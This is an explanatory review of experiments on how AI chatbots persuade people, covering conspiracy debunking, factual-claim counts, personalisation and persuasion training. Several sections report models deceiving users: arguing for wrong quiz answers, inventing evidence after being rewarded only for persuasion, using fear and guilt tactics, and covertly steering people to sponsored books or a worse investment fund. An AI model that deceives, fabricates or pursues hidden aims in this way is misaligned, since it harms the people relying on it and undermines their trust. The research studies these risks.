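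In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where participants had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below the starting level. One participant was 49% sure at the start that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, 99% sure after talking to standard GPT-4o, and 10% sure after the correction.

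On average, the correction undid the increase in belief, but people still believed the theory more than those who had talked to the debunking chatbot from the start. In the first experiment, belief among those who started with the debunking chatbot ended 12.1 points below its starting level.

The conditions were also close to ideal for correcting false beliefs. The correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims each person had heard, and followed an admission that the first chatbot might have misled them. Outside an experiment, people may never learn that a chatbot gave them false information. Because every participant received the correction, these experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

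### Who moved most

Costello and colleagues pooled the four experiments to look for traits that predicted larger changes in belief. For each kind of person, they estimated the gap between belief after bunking and belief after debunking. The estimated gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter.

Among people's own traits, attitudes to AI best predicted how far their beliefs moved. People moved 5.4 points further for each standard deviation of extra trust in AI, and 4.2 points less for each standard deviation of more frequent use. More educated people moved slightly less. Women moved somewhat further than men, mainly when the chatbot argued against the theory. Political identity, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict movement.

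Frequent users may have learned where chatbots go wrong, or people who are hard to persuade may use them more. The analysis can't separate these explanations, because the researchers did not assign trust or habits at random. The distance also varied by topic. It was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job, but 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51, the American military base linked with stories about aliens.

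### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

The quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* is a cleaner test because each of its ten questions had one right and one wrong answer, and quiz takers could earn money for choosing correctly. The persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human, argued for the wrong answer on a random selection of the questions. Quiz takers knew only that their partner could be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

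Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Many of them would have chosen the right answer anyway, so the gap overstates how much more persuasive Claude was when it argued for the truth. A fairer comparison is with people who took the quiz alone.

| Persuader | Accuracy when arguing for the right answer | Accuracy when arguing for the wrong answer |
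|---|---|---|
| Nobody (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. In a follow-up with different questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 raised accuracy by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5. People who are already right 70% of the time have more room to get worse than to improve, so these results don't show that lies are more persuasive than the truth.

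Claude's influence faded over the quiz mainly when it was deceptive. The rate at which people followed it to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while the rate for right answers did not reliably change. People also followed Claude less often (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%) after a question on which they had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer despite its arguments. Resisting a human persuader in the same way made no difference to how often people followed that persuader afterwards.

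People need some knowledge of a subject to notice when a model is wrong about it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5. In students' first conversations, which covered questions they had answered confidently, the model persuaded 84% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions they had felt least sure about, the model was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. The first result comes from an unplanned analysis, but it would help explain the conspiracy experiments, which deliberately recruited people who were unsure.

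A plausible explanation can make a false verdict more convincing. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, studied AI systems that judged whether information was true and sometimes gave reasons. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports a preregistered experiment with 1,192 people. Deceptive explanations persuaded people more than either honest explanations or deceptive verdicts without reasons.

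Danry and colleagues found that people considered logically invalid explanations less credible, which weakened the deception. Readers can spot faulty logic from the text alone, but they need outside knowledge to notice an invented fact in an otherwise sound argument. A friendly manner may make people less likely to check for errors. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people put more trust in chatbots that were more conversational, even when the information was badly wrong.

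### Theories about events still unfolding

An honest debunker needs facts, and there may be few in the days after a shocking event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments run soon after such events, with participants who already held conspiratorial views about them. The first, with 472 participants, took place 3 to 11 days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. The second, with 1,042, took place about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

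Debunking by the model lowered people's belief in their own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump assassination attempt and 7.5 after Kirk's death, compared with a conversation about something unrelated. In each case, it also lowered belief by about six points more than a written list of the known facts did. Almost nothing was known about the Trump gunman's motives, and in those conversations the model relied less on evidence than it had with older theories. It spent more time pointing out how much was still unknown, asking what would change the person's mind and recommending credible sources.

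A model that can invent evidence does not face this shortage of material. These experiments tested only debunking, so they do not show whether a misleading model would have the advantage in the first days after an event.

The researchers also checked whether debunking one theory made people more sceptical of the next. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to kill him. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that the truth about this second attempt would stay hidden from most people. In a preregistered follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and found no effect on conspiracy beliefs about it. Those who had talked to the debunking chatbot scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

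### Corrected beliefs without lasting skill

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) examined whether correcting one falsehood teaches people to spot others, which would reduce the help they need over time. The study followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged four news headlines with images, two real and two fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and then judged new items on their own.

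People were about 21 percentage points more accurate while they had the chatbot's help, but the gain did not carry over to judging alone. Before they got any help, their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, a difference that could be chance. Their accuracy on new items they judged alone right after using the chatbot fell by 15.3 points between those sessions, and nearly all of that decline came from missing more fakes.

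Rani and colleagues interpret the larger decline as a sign of dependence on AI. The study provides much stronger evidence that people gained no skill than that they lost any. It had no group that did the same tasks without a chatbot, so tiredness or boredom could also have lowered the later scores. People's accuracy at the start of each session also did not clearly fall. Some participants thought they had learned more than was evident from the scores. Of the 67 participants, 18 began as sceptics and ended up more confident in the AI, and one of those 18 said it had taught them to check several sources.

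The style of the conversation may matter. People whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards, although they did slightly worse while it was helping them. But the researchers compared many conversational strategies, and this link was weak enough to have appeared by chance.

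## Why are these conversations persuasive?

Language models seem to persuade mainly by giving people relevant information, in larger amounts and much faster than a human can. Personal data, a friendly manner and larger models have less effect on persuasion, and in some experiments they have none. Training a model specifically to persuade can have more effect, but it tends to make the model less accurate.

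### Instructions to use facts

In the UK study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each model one of eight sets of instructions, chosen at random. The most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible. Several others came from theories of persuasion, such as moral reframing, which means presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

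The instructions to use facts worked best, moving agreement by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instructions, a gain of 27%. The next best set moved agreement by 1.4 points more than the basic instructions, and moral reframing did worse than the basic instructions. The success of the factual instructions fits poorly with theories of motivated reasoning, which predict that people will resist facts that threaten their political identity.

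Hackenburg and colleagues then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. These are statements that someone could verify or refute with evidence, such as a figure for the cost of a policy. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts, and each extra claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

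This explanation applies to attitudes, but it may not apply to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, the conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but they did not produce more action (a correlation of −0.16, which could be chance). Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the worst way to get them to sign a petition. When Claude did better than professional canvassers at raising donations, it had been instructed to give a different kind of fact, about what a donation would achieve.

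### Human length and human speed

Even a debater who knows as much as a model can't write as quickly. In the comparison with human experts, the elite debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the models' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the models' replies were about as short as the debaters' and came after about as long a wait.

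The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the requested length each day to bring the overall average to the target. If a share *p* of the conversations is complete and averaged *M* words per message, the remaining messages must average (*E* − *pM*) ÷ (1 − *p*) words to reach a target average of *E*. For example, if the target is 51 words and the first 40% of conversations averaged 60, the next request would be for (51 − 24) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. In the end, the restricted models averaged 55 words and 92 seconds per reply.

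Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. People stayed for as many turns as before, so early departures don't explain the lost lead.

Participants also rated their conversation partners on 100-point scales. The restriction lowered ratings of the models' arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and the models seemed more human to participants. This pattern fits the explanation that the models persuade people by giving them information.

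But the restriction changed several things at once. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply has time to think of objections or get bored. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to argue back. The experiment shows that length and speed together produce the models' advantage over skilled humans, but it doesn't separate their effects.

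Coaching raised the debaters' average by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The restricted models therefore made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but were no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were more persuasive on average, or the debaters had some other advantage.

### Claims and persuasion across 13 conditions

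Hackenburg and colleagues also plotted the average number of claims against the average persuasive effect for 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. A fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). The line uses a logarithmic scale for claims, so each extra claim predicts a smaller increase in persuasion than the one before. Going from 4 claims to 12 predicts the same increase as going from 12 to 36.

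The relationship was about as strong within the human groups as within the AI groups. No clear difference between humans and models remained after controlling for the number of claims.

An R² of 0.89 doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned how many claims each persuader made. A debater who has spent eight hours reading about housing policy will have more figures to cite, but will also know which objections to expect. If good answers to objections were what changed people's minds, groups with more claims would still be more persuasive. Each of the 13 points is also an average over many conversations, which cancels out most of the differences between individuals, so the number of claims could still be a poor guide to whether one particular person will change their mind.

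Explanations based on length or confident language fit the data less well. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same analysis, which suggests that length is not all that matters. Confident language helped to explain a model's advantage over paid humans in an earlier experiment, but in this one the models used fewer emphatic words than the humans did.

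If claims do cause persuasion, they could do so in at least three ways. Each claim might persuade people a little more. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them individually. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which of these explanations was right. The third would be the most worrying, since padding a weak case would then make it more convincing.

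### Taking the evidence away

A more direct test is to remove one element of the conversation at a time. *Just the facts* (November 2026) describes two experiments that did this with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first, the researchers compared a standard debunking conversation, which lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, with several altered versions.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
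|---|---|
| Standard debunking | 10.9 |
| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Model keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers announce that the model will try to persuade | 9.1 |
| Model uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The model still told people the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It might ask someone who believed a theory about the September 11 attacks to think about the victims and rescuers. These conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

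Because that version removed facts, sources and logical argument together, we can't tell which of them mattered most. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, where a chatbot that could not use factual claims was far less persuasive.

Rapport seems to have mattered little. When the researchers told the model to inform people rather than persuade them, it validated their feelings and sought common ground much less, yet belief fell just as far. Across the conversations, belief fell further when the model used more evidence and credible sources, but not when it used more rapport, storytelling or empathy. This second finding is only a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the model's instructions but not what it wrote.

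### Why shorter replies still worked

The short version in *Just the facts* used 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 in the standard version, and was no less effective. This seems to conflict with the experiment on human length and speed, in which shorter messages reduced the models' persuasive effect by about four points.

One difference is how much evidence remained. When asked for short replies, the model mostly cut the social content and kept the facts, so its claims fell by about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. Matching human debaters cut the models' claims by two-thirds. On the logarithmic scale, the smaller cut is about a third the size of the larger one and should reduce persuasion by about 1.5 points. *Just the facts* could not reliably detect an effect that small, only differences of six or seven points.

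Low sensitivity is only a partial explanation, though. The short version did slightly better than the standard one, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 points better. The predicted loss is at the edge of that range. The comparison is rough because the two projects counted claims differently and measured different kinds of belief, but it is some evidence against the idea that more claims always persuade more.

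*Just the facts* also did not delay its short replies to match human typing speed, as the other experiment did. If those delays caused some of the drop in persuasion there, the two results conflict less than they seem to.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. In the conspiracy experiments, people first told the model why they believed the theory, so it could respond to their reasons. Someone might think the flag's apparent waving shows that the Moon landings were faked, and learning that a rod held up its top edge could remove that reason. Support for a tax or a housing scheme usually rests on many considerations, such as cost, fairness and who benefits, so refuting one leaves the others in place. The number of facts may therefore matter more for changing policy attitudes, while their relevance may matter more for correcting a specific false belief.

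The two sets of results are reasonably consistent if people need some relevant evidence before they change their minds and if each additional piece has a smaller effect. To test this properly, researchers would need to vary the number of facts and their relevance separately.

### Personal data

Personalising messages made models only slightly more persuasive in the 707-issue study, though campaigns have long hoped to persuade people by tailoring messages to their age, politics or personality. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, trained models on conversations labelled with personal details, and trained a system to choose replies using those details. On average, personal data added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

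Argyle and colleagues also found little benefit. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers expressing political opinions in class. Some participants read a generic message, some read one tailored to their background and beliefs, and others had a six-turn conversation. Most approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and none was clearly more persuasive than the others. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so they do not rule out a gain as small as the one in the UK study.

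The best-known contrary result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Gallotti and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. Some of these opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 with personal details and human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Those are odds of about 1.81 to 1, which is why reports of the study describe an 81% increase in the odds.

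That figure comes from a comparison with people who debated humans, as EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion* explains, not with people who debated GPT-4 without personal data. Gizmodo's *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* adds that GPT-4 was indistinguishable from the human debaters when it had no such data. These results don't show that the data made the difference, because one version of GPT-4 can beat humans by a statistically significant margin and another can fall just short of significance even when the gap between the two versions is small. The confidence interval was also wide, from a 26% increase in the odds to a 161% increase. The UK study is better evidence because it directly compared models with and without personal data, in a far larger sample.

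The American, Canadian and Polish election experiments show how an analysis without the right comparison group can mislead. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports that personalisation came out as the most effective strategy in an unplanned analysis of three of these experiments. When Lin and colleagues ran a fourth experiment that included an untailored chatbot, they found no significant difference between it and the personalised one.

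Tailoring can also backfire. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) reports two studies of charity appeals. Messages tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in the other, and messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

Responding to the person it is talking to may still make a model more persuasive. People reveal their concerns as they talk, and even a model with no personal data can address them. Knowing someone's age and political party in advance may add little.

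### Conversation and warmth

The experiments had mixed results on how much the back-and-forth itself contributes. Conversation was clearly more persuasive than a written message in the UK study, but not in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. In the second experiment in *Just the facts*, a single message written in response to the participant's own theory had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a range of 58% to 101%.

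The amount of information in each format may explain part of the disagreement. A seven-turn conversation in the UK study had room for many more facts than a 200-word message, whereas Argyle and colleagues found much the same core arguments in all of their messages and conversations. They also tried motivational interviewing, in which the model asks people about their own reasons for changing and offers no new arguments. This was often the least effective approach and had no reliable effect on attitudes to immigration, so a discussion without new information seems to achieve little.

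Yazan and colleagues tested warmth while keeping the arguments constant. Their 407 British participants read that an invented city was planning a flood barrier and that experts recommended setting money aside for the risks. A chatbot based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Some versions greeted people, praised their questions and used emojis. Some explained the arguments in terms of the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

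The plain chatbot lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or tailoring alone made it about seven points less persuasive, but a chatbot with both did about as well as the plain one. The chatbot's style made no detectable difference to people's decisions. In every version, around 40% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it.

The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words included analogies unrelated to the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest that this padding diluted the arguments, and that emojis may have made the chatbot seem less competent. But emojis and stock praise are a superficial form of warmth, and a few minutes' talk about an imaginary city is weak evidence about a chatbot that someone has confided in for months.

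Human persuaders didn't gain from a personal style either. In the comparison with human experts, most of the experts' conversations relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, and these were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

### Model size

Models trained with more computation are more persuasive, but the gains are modest. Across the models in the UK study, a tenfold increase in training computation went with a gain of 1.6 points. The gain was 1.8 points among models that Hackenburg and colleagues had trained for conversation in the same way, which is the fairer comparison.

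Size did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had finished training with their own methods. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, which is more than the 3.2-point gain the fitted line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

Newer models may persuade more partly because they offer more facts. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a newer model instructions and 60 issues from the UK study. The model made 2.01 checkable claims per message, nearly three times the UK study's average of 0.70. The newer model is the most likely reason for the difference, but the experiment did not compare models directly.

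### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models further to make them more persuasive, which raised the effect by as much as 51%. The successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be.

The researchers trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far the participant's opinion had moved. It learned to predict that change from the conversation up to any given point. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

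Suppose someone objects to a congestion charge because it would hurt poorer drivers. One draft reply might sympathise, another might describe a discount for people on low incomes, and a third might cite figures on who drives into the city centre. The system would send the third if similar drafts had shifted people's views most in past conversations. This selection doesn't change the model that writes the drafts, but people see only the draft that seems most likely to persuade them.

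For models that anyone can download and modify, this selection added 2.3 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3. It raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An organisation without access to the largest models could use the same method. For the companies' own models, the selection added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much.

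The other method, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, produced no detectable gain in persuasiveness. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite result from an experiment with 835 people. Training on persuasive examples increased attitude change by 0.30 SD, and further training to prefer the more persuasive of two texts added only 0.03 SD.

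The two projects differ too much for the second to overturn the first. Dalmiere and colleagues used single texts instead of conversations, and measured the gain against a weak baseline, a model they had trained on conspiracy websites. In their experiment, GPT-4's texts moved people no further than a neutral text did. That is unusual in this field and suggests that their materials had little persuasive effect.

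### Persuasion and accuracy

In the UK study, 81% of the models' claims were accurate according to the automated fact-check. But the methods that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the downloadable models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

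Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average across the study was 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

The false claims may be a side effect of producing so many claims rather than the reason people are persuaded. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones made the conversations more persuasive. Imitating persuasive conversations made the models more accurate without making them less persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share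 of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Even if false claims give a persuader no special advantage, people seem to do little to screen them out. In the comparison with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as closely linked as accurate ones to the feeling of having learned a lot, so feeling well informed is a poor guide to whether the information was true.

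Training can make the problem much worse if it rewards only persuasion. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small language models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had three turns to convince a juror and a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence it made up. They rewarded it almost entirely for how far the juror moved towards a conviction.

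Before this training, the models invented about one piece of evidence per trial when the juror was hard to persuade. After 100 rounds of training, they invented more than six. In an 1804 murder case involving rumours of a ghost in Hammersmith, a model claimed that nobody had reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing, which the list of evidence did not support.

When Wei and colleagues showed the models false statements they had invented and asked whether each was true, the models sometimes said yes. As training went on, the models became worse at spotting the same false statements. Honest arguments also swayed the juror, but the reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest or fabricated. The juror was another language model, and a human might have been harder to fool.

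## Do manipulative tactics and hidden aims work?

Language models arguing for a side sometimes use manipulative tactics, such as exaggerating a danger or making someone feel guilty. These tactics seem to add little to a model's influence. Whether the model has an aim the user doesn't share matters much more. When a model quietly promotes one option to people seeking advice, many choose it, even when it leaves them worse off, and few notice the promotion.

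### How often does a model manipulate?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the largest study of manipulative tactics. Its nine experiments, all using Gemini 3 Pro, covered three subjects (public policy, investment and health) in each of three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

In the policy experiments, participants considered a national question, such as whether the UK should end a tax break for private schools, the US should require some Medicaid recipients to work, or India should set a single minimum wage nationwide. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer or better-known side effects.

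The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three conditions. In the first, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as steering people towards the risky fund, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In the second, they gave it only the hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. The third was a control group, which read one-sided cards that looked like summaries of search results, analysts' opinions or reviews by supplement users.

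A second language model then read every reply in the policy conversations and looked for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear that exaggerate or invent a danger
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning another group
- casting doubt on other people or institutions, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the person's own perception or memory.

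At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning other groups.

The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which a language model played the user. Manipulative tactics appeared in 22.3% of replies when Gemini had only a persuasive goal, but in 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. Giving a model a side to argue seems enough to produce some manipulation.

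These counts are approximate. The second model was 95% accurate on clear examples but agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on difficult cases. The eight tactics also leave out cherry-picking, so the true rate of manipulation may be higher.

### Did more tactics mean more influence?

For people who initially disagreed with the side being promoted, the simplest measure of influence is how many switched to it.

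| Subject | Read one-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On public policy, telling the model to manipulate people more than tripled how often it used manipulative tactics, but made no reliable difference to any of the four outcomes: whether people switched sides, became more convinced of their existing view, agreed to sign a petition or donated part of a bonus.

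Across all three subjects, the instructions made a reliable difference in 3 of 12 comparisons, each time in favour of the manipulative version. Two of these were in the health experiments. We can't tell whether the tactics caused the differences, because the researchers did not count tactics outside public policy. The goal-only model was also instructed not to deceive anyone, which may have limited its effect.

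The health results are also unusual in that the model with only a goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on medical topics made it stick closely to the information it had. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than in the other experiments. The health cards were also more persuasive than the other cards, perhaps because they looked like reviews from ordinary users.

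People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned another group or cast doubt on other people or institutions. These are only correlations. The model may have used fear and guilt when someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they were.

People in India differed from those in the UK and US in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, they were more willing to act on health and policy questions, even though fewer of them became more convinced of their existing view. These comparisons combined people who talked to the model with people who read the cards, so they don't show whether the model's influence differed between countries.

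### Advice from a model with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a model with a hidden objective to one without. In the study, 233 people consulted a model about imaginary purchases or personal problems. Each scenario had one good option and three that the researchers considered harmful, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself for a conflict.

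A neutral model tried to help the user. A second model had a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics. On personal problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral model, 42.3% with the hidden objective alone and 41.5% with the added tactics. For purchases, the figures were 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, which would make the effect of the hidden objective about 27 points instead of 33.)

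The added tactics may even have made people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 28.9% of people who talked to the model with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those who talked to the model with only the objective. Most people in both groups still found the model helpful.

This experiment had only about 39 people for each combination of model and type of problem, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from the tactics. A model given only an objective can also come up with its own tactics. The result shows that an operator can steer people without knowing any psychology, but psychological tactics may still help.

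*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 1,035 conversations where people sought everyday advice from models with hidden incentives. The researchers could train models to detect manipulative strategies, but the use of those strategies did not correlate with how much people's beliefs changed. Their list has 17 tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority. Smith and colleagues later built an interface that points out such tactics during a conversation.

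### Secretly sponsored books

Advertising is the most obvious reason for a company to give a chatbot an aim that its users don't share. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular eBook readers choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly made one in five of the displayed books "sponsored", so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

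Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of each person's guesses that were right, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed nothing.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
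|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference to how often people chose sponsored books, unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade them. The five models were about equally persuasive. Telling them to hide their intent made them less persuasive, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

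The chatbots rarely made plainly false claims. They praised the sponsored books and described them in about 67 more words than the others. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Playing down the other books in this way predicted people's choices better than praising the sponsored ones did, although the researchers did not assign the tactics at random. None of Akbulut and colleagues' eight tactics would cover it, which may help explain why counts of manipulative tactics predict influence so poorly.

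Whether anyone ended up with a worse book is less clear. The sponsored books were selected at random, so on average they were as good as the rest. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between conditions. The experiment is strong evidence that a chatbot can redirect people's choices without their noticing, which harms the process of choosing. To measure harm to the outcome, researchers need a choice in which one option is worse for everyone.

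### An investment with one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed such a choice. Participants first decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that followed the same invented stock index but charged different fees. Fund A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Fund B took 6 units and 3%.

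If someone invests *x* units each time, Fund A leaves them with (*x* − 2) × 0.91 and Fund B with (*x* − 6) × 0.97, both multiplied by the same market growth. Before growth, a payment of 50 becomes 43.7 in Fund A and 42.7 in Fund B, while a payment of 90 becomes 80.1 in Fund A and 81.5 in Fund B. Fund A is better for payments up to 66 units and Fund B for larger ones.

Growth is the same in both funds, so the better fund pays more whether the market rises or falls. Nobody can justify choosing the worse one by a preference for risk or safety, whereas they could in the DeepMind experiments, which used a safe fund and a risky one.

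Some participants chose alone. Others could ask a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to steer them subtly towards a randomly picked fund. A further group consulted another participant, who earned £2.50 if the investor chose a particular fund. The table gives the share of investors who chose the better fund.

| Adviser | Adviser promoted the better fund | Adviser promoted the worse fund |
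|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 63.7% |
| Chatbot, no stated interest | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from a bank with a disclosed interest | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

For every 100 investors, the chatbot with no stated interest led about 23 more to the better fund when it promoted that one, and about 29 more to the worse fund when it promoted the other. Each extra person in the worse fund lost money, about 2% of the fund's final value for someone investing 50 units at a time. An attitude survey can't count people who are made worse off in this way, because political opinions have no correct answer.

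People also resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, though far too little to make it harmless. As in the quiz with right and wrong answers, they had less room to improve than to get worse. Good advice achieved about 65% of the possible improvement, while bad advice did about 46% of the possible damage.

Bad advice misled many people even when the choice was one that most got right on their own. Among people whose payments made Fund B the better choice, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did when the chatbot with no stated interest promoted Fund A. Some of them may have been following a rule of thumb they couldn't defend, such as choosing the lower percentage fee. That rule would have led people who invested less to the wrong fund, and only 28.1% of them chose correctly without advice. With good advice from the same chatbot, 74.4% did.

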